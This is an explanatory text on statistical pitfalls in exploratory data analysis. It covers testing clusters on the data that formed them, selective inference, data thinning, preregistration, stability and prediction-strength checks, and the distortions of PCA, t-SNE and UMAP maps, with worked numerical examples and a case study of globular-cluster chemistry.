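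t = (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.144 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 17

A t-statistic beyond about 2 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value here is below 1 in 10³⁰, even though there are no groups. Adding patients makes the problem worse, because t is about √(3n) for n patients, which would be 173 for 10,000 patients.

New data are the usual remedy when a hypothesis has been tested on the data that suggested it, but they do not help if the groups are defined by the value being compared. Suppose the doctor recruits 100 more patients, assigns each to the nearer of the two old centres, and compares the new groups. The averages are again about 0.25 and 0.75, and t is again about 17. Holding out half of the original patients would fail in the same way. She assigned patients by the same value that she then compared, and people below a cut-off always have a lower average than people above it. The new data would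 be a fair test of whether the groups differ in something that played no part in the assignment, such as blood pressure.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets of pure noise, each with 100 cases and two columns. They clustered each dataset into three groups and tested whether two of the groups differed. The p-values were far too small. When they clustered one set of cases, assigned a second set to the same groups by similarity and tested only the second set, the p-values were still far too small. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same with k-means.

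Biologists often use the same data to find a pattern and to test it. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells, cluster the cells to find candidate cell types, and then test which genes differ between the clusters. The widely used program Seurat runs such tests and includes a note that users should interpret the p-values cautiously because the same genes were used to form the clusters.

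### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues' remedy keeps all the data and changes the calculation. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true averages are equal. They calculate this probability only among datasets that would have led to the same clusters. The method, called selective inference, works as follows for two clusters whose averages are a distance d apart:

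1. Imagine sliding the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their averages, without changing anything else, until the distance is φ.
2. Run the clustering method again on the altered data.
3. Collect into a set S all the values of φ for which the method returns the same two clusters.
4. Calculate p = Pr(φ ≥ d) / Pr(φ is in S), counting only values in S in the numerator, and using the distribution that φ would have if the true averages were equal.

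Suppose 100 patients all have the same true blood sugar, and their readings differ only because of measurement error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. K-means with two clusters splits them near the average, and the means of the two halves are about 1.6 units apart. The standard error of the gap is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so the gap is 8 standard errors and the ordinary p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵.

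The nearest readings on either side of the split will typically be about 0.025 apart. If the groups slide together by more than that, some readings cross the boundary and k-means returns different groups. So S consists of the distances above 1.575, and

p = Pr(φ ≥ 1.6) / Pr(φ ≥ 1.575) ≈ 0.37

A gap of 1.6 is not unusual for readings that k-means has split this way. If an empty stretch 0.5 wide had separated the groups, S would have started at 1.1 and p would have been about 3 in 100 million.

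The guarantee is that if two clusters really have the same true average, a test at the 5% level will wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time, given that those clusters came up for testing. Gao and colleagues checked it on 2,000 noise datasets for each of several sizes and noise levels, using four kinds of hierarchical clustering, and the p-values came out evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should. They also tried it on blood cells whose types were known beforehand. They clustered 600 cells of one type, memory T cells, into three groups, and did the same with a mixture of 200 cells from each of three types:

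| Cells | Ordinary p-values for the three pairs of clusters | Selective p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 600 memory T cells | all below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20, 0.27, 0.70 |
| 200 each of three types | all below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸², 1 × 10⁻⁷³ |

The test can also miss real differences. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length, using average linkage. For two clusters of the same species, the selective p-value was 0.59, while the ordinary one was 0.004. But for three pairs of clusters from different species, the selective p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, even though the clusters look far apart on the plot. In each of these pairs, the observed distance was only just large enough for the method to return those clusters. Part of the loss of power comes from extra conditions that make the calculation feasible. Chen and Witten's version for k-means, for example, counts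 only datasets in which every intermediate step of the algorithm would come out the same.

Biologists usually want to know which genes differ between clusters, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the method to test one measured variable at a time.

All of this assumes that each case has its own true value and that the recorded value adds normally distributed noise, independent between cases, with a known standard deviation σ. In practice σ is unknown. Gao and colleagues prove that overestimating σ keeps false positives below the chosen rate in large samples, though it makes real differences harder to detect.

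The choice of σ also determines what a significant result means. For the 100 patients spread evenly between 0 and 1, the selective p-value is about 0.2 if σ is 0.29, the standard deviation of all the values, but below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ if σ is a laboratory error of 0.01. The tiny p-value is correct, because with such accurate measurements the patients in the upper half really do have higher blood sugar than those in the lower half. But they aren't two kinds of patient. A significant result from this test means that two clusters differ by more than noise, and points along a continuous range can do that too.

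### Data thinning

A second remedy splits each measurement instead of the patients. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to divide one number into two independent parts that add up to it.

Counts are the simplest example. Suppose an instrument finds 20 copies of a gene's transcript in a cell, and that such counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events. A biologist tosses a coin for each copy to assign it to pile A or pile B, and gets 11 in A and 9 in B. A Poisson count with an average of λ has the same distribution as the sum of two independent Poisson counts with averages of λ/2, and the coin tosses split the count into two such counts. Once the cell's true average is known, the number in pile A doesn't help predict the number in pile B.

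She does this for every gene in every cell, clusters the cells using only the A counts, and then compares the clusters using only the B counts. The A counts determine each cell's cluster, so she doesn't need the B counts to assign it to one. This avoids the problem with the test on new patients, where she assigned cells to clusters using the same counts she then compared. If the cells differ only by chance, the clusters are unrelated to the B counts and an ordinary 5% test will be wrong 5% of the time. However, each step has only half the information. She can use a biased coin to give one step more, but the other step then gets less.

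For normally distributed measurements, the analyst draws the first part from a normal distribution centred on half the recorded value, with variance σ²/4, and the second part is the remainder. She has to know the noise variance σ². If she uses a wrong value s², the parts have a covariance of (σ² − s²)/4 and are not independent. Suppose the true variance is 1, she uses 0.5, and she has 100 patients who differ only by noise. The correlation between the parts is then 1/3. If she splits the patients into two groups using the first part and tests whether the groups differ on the second, she will find a significant difference about three times in four.

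Neufeld and colleagues used thinning in simulations to choose the number of clusters. They fitted k-means to one part of each dataset, scored the result on the other, and averaged the scores over 2,000 datasets. The average score was best at the true number of clusters, whether that was 4 or 10. When they fitted and scored on the same data, the score kept improving as they added clusters.

*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) argues that the method doesn't work in practice for testing differences after clustering. The analyst needs the variance within each true group, which she can't estimate without knowing the groups. If there are real groups, the variance of all the data is too large because it includes the differences between them. Using it makes the two parts negatively correlated, which also produces false positives. Overestimating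 the variance was the safe error in selective inference, so the two remedies aren't interchangeable when σ is uncertain. An analyst with separate information about the noise, such as repeated measurements of the same samples, can use either.

Some data can't be thinned at all. For example, a single yes or no can't be divided into two independent parts. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) also points out that the recipe fails for the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, because the split would depend on the unknown quantity the analyst wants to learn about.

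### Preregistration

Thinning and selective inference need a model of the noise. Researchers who collect their own data can instead choose their analysis before seeing any data. In preregistration, they file a dated plan that states their hypotheses, how they will collect data and which tests they will run.

In *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018), Brian Nosek and colleagues argue that researchers easily mistake an explanation they thought of afterwards for a prediction, because hindsight makes results seem obvious. They argue that preregistration, or filing an analysis plan in advance, protects researchers from this mistake as well as informing readers. P-values keep their usual meaning for the planned tests, and researchers may still explore the data freely if they label the results as exploratory. Gelman and Loken similarly doubt researchers who insist that they would have analysed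 any data in the same way, since researchers who had really decided beforehand could have preregistered.

Aba Szollosi and colleagues disagree in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), which grew out of a draft called *Preregistration is redundant, at best*. They think the deeper problem is weak theory. A researcher can preregister an arbitrary hunch, get a significant result and understand no more than before. A precise theory predicts what the data should look like and leaves few choices open, with or without a filed plan. They also doubt that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories.

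The study of red and pink clothing partly supports both sides. A preregistered plan naming the colours and the days would have made the p-value meaningful. But the theory was vague enough to allow many plans, and preregistering one of them wouldn't have made it less vague. Szollosi and colleagues are right that a plan doesn't improve a hypothesis, but this is a weak objection to using preregistration to control error rates, which is useful even when the theories are poor.

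Preregistration does not prevent double dipping on clusters. The doctor could file a plan to run k-means with two centres and compare the groups with a t-test, follow it exactly, and still get a t of about 17 from evenly spread patients.

### Should a prediction count for more?

A scientist can build a theory to fit a known fact, which philosophers call accommodation, or her theory can predict a fact she didn't use to build it. Philosophers of science have long asked whether a predicted fact supports a theory more strongly than an accommodated one. Most people find prediction more impressive, but the theory and the fact are the same in both cases, and it isn't obvious why the evidence should depend on how someone came up with the theory.

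"Prediction" and "accommodation" have had more than one meaning. According to Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, early writers distinguished them by whether the theory came before the data were known. Many later writers ask instead whether the scientist designed the theory to fit the data. On that view, a fact known for a century can still count as predicted if it played no part in the theory's construction.

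*State of the field* discusses a scientist who announces, after gathering her evidence, that her theory predicts it. She seems dishonest, and one natural explanation is that she claims more support for her theory than it has. This intuition is weak evidence that prediction matters, since people also dislike being lied to about things that don't matter.

A curve with six adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any six points, so a perfect fit to six patients is no reason to trust it for the seventh. Treating chance features of a sample as if they were general is called overfitting. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this risk. Someone who sees only the finished theory can't tell whether its maker was careful,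 and a successful prediction is evidence that she was. The prediction matters less to someone who can inspect the method and finds that it penalises complexity properly.

Dellsén argues that accommodation even has one advantage over prediction. When a scientist builds her theory around the data, this suggests that nobody manipulated or fabricated them, because she could choose a theory to match whatever came up. A scientist who has publicly committed to a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. In any particular case, a serious risk of overfitting could outweigh this reason to trust the data. The motive is also a reason to have someone else collect the data for a preregistered test.

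If Hitchcock and Sober are right, testing a pattern on the data that suggested it is acceptable in principle. The selective test uses the same 100 readings to find the groups and to judge them, but it is still sound if the noise model is correct, because the calculation allows for what k-means would have done with other readings. It's much harder to do the same for a person who looked through forty plots and found one interesting, since nobody can know what she would have noticed in different data. She is usually better off writing down a question and then collecting new data to test it.

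## What does it show when a pattern comes back in new samples?

New patients don't come with a record of which group they belong to, so the doctor can't count a clustering's errors on them as she can with a prediction rule. The best she can do is cluster the new patients too and see whether she gets the same groups. A second sample is often too expensive, so researchers usually imitate one by splitting or resampling the data they have.

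One check is stability, which is how little the groups change when the data or arbitrary choices in the analysis change. The other is generalisability, which is how well the groups found in one part of the data predict those found in another.

### Stability and the adjusted Rand index

An analyst can measure the stability of a clustering in four steps:

1. Draw two random subsamples, each with, say, 70% of the patients.
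2. Cluster each subsample into k groups.
3. Compare the two groupings on the patients who are in both subsamples.
4. Repeat many times and average the agreement.

The comparison in step 3 has to ignore the names of the groups, since group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. The adjusted Rand index does this by counting pairs of patients. Let n_ij be the number of patients in group i of the first grouping and group j of the second, let aᵢ and bⱼ be the sizes of those groups, and write C(m, 2) = m(m − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among m patients. Then

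ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

- S = Σ C(n_ij, 2) is the number of pairs that both groupings put together.
- M = ½ [Σ C(aᵢ, 2) + Σ C(bⱼ, 2)] is the value S would have if two groupings with these totals agreed perfectly.
- E = Σ C(aᵢ, 2) × Σ C(bⱼ, 2) / C(n, 2) is the value of S expected by chance, for n patients in all.

Suppose ten patients are in both subsamples. Each run splits them into two groups of five, and one patient from each group switches between runs. Then S is 6 + 6 = 12, M is 20 and E is 20 × 20 / 45, or about 8.9, so the ARI is 3.1 / 11.1 = 0.28. The ARI is low even though the runs place eight of the ten patients alike, because two random groupings would also place many patients alike. With two large, equal groups and a share p of patients switching, the ARI is about (1 − 2p)². An ARI of 0.64 then means that 10% of patients switched, and 0.5 means that about 15% did.

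The analyst also has to decide how much to change the data. In *Clustering stability* (2010), von Luxburg points out that very small subsamples may destroy the groups the analyst is looking for, while subsamples that contain nearly all the data will produce matching clusters whatever the data look like.

Analysts often use stability to choose the number of groups. Suppose the patients form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. If the analyst asks for two groups, k-means can split the square horizontally or vertically. The two splits are equally good, so chance differences between subsamples decide which one it makes. If she asks for five groups, it has to split one of the four clusters, and which one it splits will vary between subsamples. It gives the same grouping every time only when she asks for four groups.

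Instability also tends to rise with k in data that have no groups. Some analysts correct for this by dividing the instability of the real data by that of data simulated from a null model. Von Luxburg wrote in 2010 that nobody had compared such corrections thoroughly and that, in her experience, they often had no effect.

### Predicting one half's groups from the other half

A check of generalisability looks more like an ordinary held-out test. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, proposed this procedure:

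1. Split the patients at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Cluster each half separately into k groups.
3. Assign each test patient to the nearest of the training half's centres.
4. For each group in the test half, calculate the share of its pairs of members that the training centres also put together.
5. Take the lowest of these shares, and average it over several random splits.

The result is the prediction strength of k groups. For a single split, with n_j patients in test group j,

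ps(k) = min over j of [pairs in group j that the training centres keep together] / C(n_j, 2)

If the training centres put eight of a test group's ten members in one group and two in another, 28 + 1 = 29 of the 45 pairs stay together, a share of 0.64. Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest k whose prediction strength is above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9. A single group always scores 1, so this rule can select k = 1, which the silhouette and the variance ratio can't do.

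On 50 simulated datasets of 200 points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, the rule returned one group every time, while the variance ratio always returned two. With three round clusters, the rule was right in 49 of 50 trials. With two long, thin clusters, it was right in only 27, and in 19 it returned four groups because k-means had split the long clusters.

Their real-data example was gene activity in tumours from 85 breast cancer patients, in which earlier researchers had found at least four classes of the disease. The split between the two main branches had a prediction strength of only 0.59. Among pairs of the four classes, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.92. The low scores don't show that the classes are unreal, because each half had only about 42 patients, and Tibshirani and Walther expected halving the sample to lower the score.

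Many clustering methods have no centres, so researchers now often train a classifier instead. The classifier learns to predict the training half's groups from the patients' measurements and then predicts groups for the test half. Its score is the ARI between its predictions and the groups the clustering method found when run on the test half alone.

In both versions, the test half's groups stand in for labels, but they come from another run of the same method. A clustering can separate pairs of points that belong together or join pairs that belong apart. Tibshirani and Walther found that the test half's groups give a reasonable estimate of the first kind of error but a poor one of the second when k is too small. If there are three real groups and the analyst asks for two, the method may merge the same two groups in both halves, and the check will not detect the error.

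### Stable answers in data without groups

Both checks fail on the earlier example of patients spread evenly along a line. Suppose the doctor splits 1,000 such patients into two halves and runs k-means with two centres on each half. Both boundaries fall close to 0.5 and are about 0.015 apart on average, so only about 15 of the 1,000 patients lie between them and change groups. The ARI and the prediction strength are both about 0.94, so the rule would report at least two groups.

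The prediction strength rule succeeded on the ten-dimensional cube because of the cube's symmetry. K-means can split the cube equally well across any of its ten dimensions, so it usually cuts the training and test halves in different directions. If one measurement varied more than the other nine, the best cut would always be across that measurement. With enough patients, k-means would find that cut in both halves, and the prediction strength would be high although the data still had no groups.

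Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), proved a general result of this kind. They measure the instability of a method A at sample size m as

instab(A, m) = E[ d(A(S₁), A(S₂)) ]

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples of m cases, and d is the probability that two random members of the population are together in one grouping and apart in the other. Their theorem covers methods that minimise an objective, such as the sum of squared errors in k-means, and that come close to the population's best value as the sample grows. If exactly one grouping of the population is best, the instability goes to zero.

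With enough cases, the grouping found in any sample is nearly the best one for the population. Since there is only one best grouping, every nearly best grouping must be close to it, so two samples produce similar groupings. This proof does not require the population to contain groups.

They also proved that certain symmetries make a method unstable however large the sample is. In one of their examples, the values form two clear groups, spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with half the cases in each. If the analyst asks for three groups, k-means has to split one of the intervals. Centres at 2, 13 and 15 fit exactly as well as centres at 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable. But if the upper interval has slightly more than half of the cases, splitting it is the only best solution, and the three-group result becomes stable even though the data still have only two groups.

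The table shows how often k-means would split the same interval in two independent samples if the upper interval has 51% of the cases.

| Cases in each sample | Chance that both samples split the same interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99% |

As the samples grow, the wrong answer looks more and more reliable. Real data are hardly ever perfectly symmetric, so Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability isn't a suitable tool for choosing the number of groups. They regarded the cases where it had worked as exceptions. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later showed in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* that whether k-means is stable depends entirely on the number of optimal solutions.

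### Shamir and Tishby's reply

Shamir and Tishby, in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples* (2007), tried to explain why practitioners had found stability useful. They accept that every number of groups typically becomes stable eventually, but argue that some become stable faster. In their main example, the population is a mixture of three bell curves of unequal size. When the data are split into k groups, the instability shrinks roughly like c/√m, where m is the sample size and c depends on k. If neighbouring curves are seven standard deviations apart, their bounds put c below about 0.0025 for three groups, above 0.03 for two and above 0.4 for four. The ratios between these values of c don't depend on m, so a larger sample doesn't make it harder to see that three is the most stable number. In simulations with up to about 4 million cases, the ratios stayed roughly constant and the method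 did not fail more often as the samples grew.

The differences come largely from the boundaries between groups. A small shift in a boundary moves many cases into another group if the boundary runs through a crowded region, and almost none if it runs through a gap. A year later, Shamir and Tishby's *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* extended the analysis to k-means on a wide range of populations and again found that the density of cases along the boundaries matters. It also found that a coarser grouping can be more stable. When three clusters were separate but one was further away than the others, two groups were more stable than three.

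Their reply convincingly defends ranking the candidates. If a population has well-separated groups, the right number of groups will often be the most stable. But some candidate always ranks first, even if none is any good. Shamir and Tishby note that their theorem is about reliably detecting the most stable model, not about whether a stable model is "really a 'good' model". The ranking also can't fairly compare one group with larger numbers of groups because, as von Luxburg and Ben-David point out, a method that always returns the same trivial clustering is perfectly stable.

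Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that a clustering is stable when few cases lie near its boundaries, and gave counterexamples showing that a stable clustering can also have many cases there. On the evenly spread line, the middle is as crowded as the rest, yet the boundary hardly moves. If half the patients had values from 0 to 0.2 and the other half from 0.8 to 1, nobody would change groups and the ARI would be 1. The doctor's 0.94 is therefore hard to interpret until she knows that evenly spread patients also give 0.94, so she needs a null model here for the same reason as with the silhouette.

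*ERICA* (2026) describes replicability as "necessary but not sufficient" for reliable findings. Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, note that simple groupings are often disproportionately stable without being informative, and they recommend measuring generalisability as well. That is sensible, because a classifier can expose a grouping that depends on quirks of one half of the data. It wouldn't help on the evenly spread line, though, where stability and generalisability both score high for the same reason.

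A pattern can be real even if it often fails to come back in new samples. Suppose five of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. A subsample may include only two or three of them, so clustering will often miss their group. A doctor would be right not to trust a clustering that finds the group only occasionally, even though the disease is real.

### How often results change in practice

The theorems describe large samples and idealised methods. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested popular methods for clustering, dimension reduction and feature importance on about 25 public datasets, from breast cancer measurements to recordings of frog calls. Feature importance ranks the input variables by how much a predictive model relies on them.

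For clustering and dimension reduction, they drew 100 random subsamples of 70% of each dataset, ran each method on every subsample, and compared the results for the cases that pairs of subsamples shared. In separate tests they added random noise to the data. Dimension reduction produces positions, not groups, so they clustered the positions and compared those groups. They also checked whether each case kept the same near neighbours.

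No clustering method was the most stable on every dataset. On average, k-means with carefully spread starting centres and a version of spectral clustering, which groups cases through links between similar ones, did best, and single linkage did worst. Clustering results were much more stable than feature importance rankings. Results after dimension reduction were not reliable even when the method stayed the same.

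Gan and colleagues also compared different methods on the same data. Most pairs of clustering methods had an ARI of around 0.5, and the figure was similar for clusters found after dimension reduction. Even two versions of k-means that differ only in how they choose their starting centres fell short of perfect agreement, with an ARI of 0.81. An ARI of 0.5 is far above chance, so the methods pick up some of the same structure in the data. But two researchers who picked different standard methods could easily assign many of the same patients to different groups.

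One of the datasets had gene measurements from breast cancers with five known classes. After dimension reduction, none of the methods recovered the classes at all, but the groups they returned were moderately stable. A researcher without the labels would have seen that the groups were stable, but not that they failed to match the classes.

Their most quoted result is that they found no association between how accurately a model predicted and how stable its feature importance ranking was. On most datasets, the line relating the two was flat. This fits the earlier example of house prices, in which models of equal accuracy relied on different variables. The result doesn't extend to clustering, where Gan and colleagues had no separate measure of accuracy to compare with stability. It also comes from scattered points on a limited number of datasets, so it can't rule out a weak relationship. Still,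 a researcher who wants to know whether a ranking is stable should resample the data and check, rather than rely on the accuracy score.

### Eight groups of stars

Chang and colleagues applied both checks to the question of which globular clusters share a common origin. A globular cluster is a dense group of 100,000 to 10 million stars that formed at the same time. The stars' chemical make-up may preserve traces of the cluster's origin. The researchers used a survey of the Milky Way that records the abundance of 19 elements in each star. After quality filtering, they had 3,286 stars from globular clusters, which they split at random into 2,628 for training and 658 held out.

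Their stability test was stricter than the usual one because a grouping could score well only if it held up when both the stars and the data preparation changed. They drew two subsamples of the training stars and prepared each in a randomly chosen way, varying the number of elements (7, 11 or 19) and the methods for filling in missing values and reducing dimensions. They then clustered both subsamples and calculated the ARI on the shared stars. They repeated this for several clustering methods and every number of groups from 2 to 30.

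The most stable clustering had two groups, which largely matched a division astronomers already knew, between younger stars rich in iron and older stars poor in it. Chang and colleagues chose the second most stable, k-means with eight groups, because they hoped to find something new. This was a reasonable choice for exploration, but if they had gone by stability alone, they would have stopped at two.

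Some of the eight groups were much more stable than others. For each group, the researchers measured how often the same stars stayed together across the different preparations. They also trained a classifier on the training stars' groups and compared its predictions for the held-out stars with a separate clustering of those stars. They judged groups 1, 2, 6 and 8 trustworthy enough to interpret. The groups changed little when the researchers varied the cut-offs for data quality.

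One swarm supplies most of the stars in each of groups 1 and 2. NGC 0104 supplies 70% of group 2, and all of its stars are in that group. NGC 6121 supplies 55% of group 1, and 98.8% of its stars are in that group. Astronomers had assigned the stars to swarms by position, while the clustering used only chemistry, so the match is good evidence that the clustering picks up real chemical similarity. It is weaker evidence for a new connection between swarms, which the study aimed to find.

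The random split also made the held-out test easier, because stars from the same swarm resemble each other chemically and the split put some in the training set and others in the held-out set. Testing a medical rule on new scans of the patients used to develop it has the same problem. Holding out whole swarms would show whether the groups are informative about swarms that the classifier has never seen.

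Chang and colleagues acknowledge that astronomers describe the chemistry of the Milky Way's stars as a continuous spectrum, and that some earlier studies doubted whether anyone could cluster these data with confidence. Their checks support the claim that other researchers who use this survey, and make any of the tested choices, will find much the same four groups. Astronomers could use these groups to describe the stars or to choose which ones to study next. The checks don't settle whether the stars form distinct groups, because a method can divide a continuum in the same places every time.

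Whether the stars in a group share a birthplace is a question about their history, and answering it requires evidence that the clustering didn't use. Chang and colleagues suggest looking at estimates of the stars' ages, other sky surveys and simulations of how the galaxy formed. For example, if stars from different swarms in group 8 turned out to have unrelated ages, the group could be stable even though its stars didn't share a birthplace.

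## What can be read off a two-dimensional map of complex data?

Researchers often show groups, such as the eight groups of stars, on a two-dimensional map with one dot for each case and similar cases close together. An exact plot would need 19 axes for stars described by 19 elements, and thousands for cells described by the activity of their genes. Because the map has only two axes, every mapping method preserves some relations between cases and loses others.

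### Why flattening distorts

Three dots on paper can all be 1 cm from one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth dot 1 cm from each of them would have to be off the page. In general, n equally distant points need at least n − 1 dimensions.

Data with many measurements contain many nearly equidistant points. If patients differ only by chance on 1,000 independent measurements with equal variance, the distance between two patients varies by only about 2% from pair to pair.

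A flat map has to misplace them badly. Let a be the smallest distance between two dots and b the largest, and draw a disc of radius a/2 around each dot. The discs don't overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius b + a/2 around any one dot. Comparing areas gives n(a/2)² ≤ (b + a/2)², so

b/a ≥ (√n − 1)/2

For 10,000 equidistant patients, some pair on the map must be at least 49 times as far apart as some other pair.

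A flat map can fail even to keep neighbours together, which its defenders say is all it has to do. On paper, a dot can have at most five neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another, but a case described by many measurements can have hundreds. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for almost all possible networks of neighbours among n cases, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the network grows like log n. Real data aren't a random draw from all possible networks, so an analyst can't use the theorem to work out how much her own map has lost.

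### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis makes a flat map in four steps:

1. Subtract the average from each column.
2. Find the direction w₁ along which the cases have the largest variance.
3. Find the direction w₂, at right angles to w₁, with the largest remaining variance.
4. Plot each case x at the point (w₁·x, w₂·x).

For the eight patients, with blood sugar in mg/dL, the two directions together keep 95% of the variance.

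Principal component analysis projects the cases onto the plane where they are most spread out. Projection never lengthens a distance, so two dots that are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the data. An empty strip between two groups of dots is also a real gap in the sample. Dots that are close together on the map may be far apart in a direction it leaves out, and groups that overlap on the map may be separate in the data.

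The directions themselves are harder to interpret. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets with the same principal components. One is a single bell-shaped cloud, one is a mixture of several such clouds, and one traces the outline of a dinosaur.

### Waves from smooth data

Dyer and Kording were commenting on a 2023 paper by Maxwell Shinn, who found that principal component analysis produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are time-shifted copies of one another. A blog post by Konstantin (2012) gives an example that anyone can run. It takes one signal of 50 random levels, each held for five time steps, and makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The leading components are sine and cosine waves, although the signal has no rhythm.

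The waves come from the arithmetic. In these data the covariance between two time points depends only on the gap m between them, so call it c(m). For any wave that fits a whole number of cycles into the signal,

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(θj) = cos(θi) · Σₘ c(m) cos(θm)

Multiplying the covariance table by the wave gives the same wave, rescaled, which is what defines a principal component. This holds for any c. Smoothness affects only the order of the waves, putting the slow ones first.

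Random drift has a similar effect. Suppose a patient has 1,000 blood measurements every day for a year, each drifting up or down by independent random steps, and an analyst plots each day as a dot on the first two principal components. The k-th component holds about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first two hold 61% and 15%. If t runs from 0 to 1 over the year, a day's position is proportional to cos(πt) on the first axis and cos(2πt) on the second. Since cos(2u) = 2cos²(u) − 1, the days lie along a parabola. The map keeps 76% of the variance, but the analyst might wrongly conclude from it that an illness reached a turning point at midsummer, when the measurements only drifted at random.

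The geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues coloured maps of the continents by the principal components of gene frequencies, and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that the same patterns appear without such migrations if people are genetically more similar to those who live nearby. The migrations may still have happened, but the waves alone aren't good evidence for them.

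### t-SNE and UMAP

The maps with tight, well-separated islands that fill biology papers usually come from t-SNE (2008) or UMAP (2018). Both methods place the dots so as to match neighbour relations. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how t-SNE works:

1. For each case i, give every other case j a share of i's attention that falls with distance: P(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ/2σᵢ²), where the sum leaves out i itself.
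2. Choose σᵢ so that the shares are spread over a set effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the analyst picks.
3. Average the two directions to get one figure Pᵢⱼ per pair, scaled so that all pairs sum to 1.
4. Give each pair of dots on the map a figure Qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance on the map).
5. Move the dots, step by step, to reduce KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ).

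The sum in step 5 increases a lot when close neighbours are placed far apart, but a pair of distant cases adds almost nothing wherever its dots are placed, so the method does little to preserve large distances. Step 2 also removes differences in density. If one group is twice as spread out as another, its members get a σ twice as large, and the two groups look about the same size on the map.

UMAP works similarly. In Marina Meilă's version, from her talk *Unsupervised Learning*, it links each case to its k nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, and starts from a rough layout of dots, one for each case. It then repeatedly pulls a linked pair of dots together and pushes a randomly chosen dot away.

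| | Principal components | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | never longer than in the data, often shorter | near neighbours partly kept, long distances not |
| Group size | shown as spread along the two axes | not kept |
| Gaps | a gap is real, but real gaps may be hidden | strong gaps usually appear, but a gap may be weak or false |
| Shape | a shadow of the true shape | not reliable |

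Other researchers have proved that if the data contain round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them. Bergam and colleagues found that the reverse inference, from islands on the map to clusters in the data, fails. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in step 1 by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the map stays the same. For example, if distances are 1 within two groups and 3 between them, the silhouette is 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1 and 3 into 10.05 and 10.44, which lowers the silhouette to 0.04 without changing the t-SNE map.

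The same cancellation can be useful. Adding 5,000 pure-noise measurements, each with variance 0.01, to the first dataset would also increase every squared distance by about 100, and t-SNE would still find the two groups. A well-separated cluster on the map may therefore be a strong group in noisy data or a weak one that t-SNE has exaggerated, and the map is the same in both cases.

When the cases are almost equidistant, tiny changes to the data can greatly change the map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, altered the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different maps. In another test, they drew 400 points, each with 2,000 measurements, from two bell-shaped clouds, and t-SNE showed two islands. When they added one point at the overall average, the islands vanished. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to nearly every point than any other point is, so the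 added point became the nearest neighbour of almost all the others.

A map can also show gaps that are not in the data. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that t-SNE, and especially UMAP, broke a continuous path of developing human forebrain cells into pieces. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) recounts the criticism of a UMAP map from a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers. The dots, coloured by self-reported race, appeared to form well-defined clusters, which the paper calls an artefact of UMAP.

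### Cells in the shape of an elephant

Chari and Pachter (2023) started a sharp dispute over these maps with *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. Biologists commonly reduce thousands of gene measurements per cell to a few dozen principal components, then to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on such maps with its 30 nearest in the gene measurements. They scored the mismatch by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of cells on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The averages were consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. In the larger datasets, the reduction to principal components had already lost many of the neighbours, so t-SNE and UMAP did not cause all of the mismatch.

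Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while keeping the distances between cells as well as it could. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two scores, which measured how well a map kept the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. They concluded that such maps are counter-productive even for exploration.

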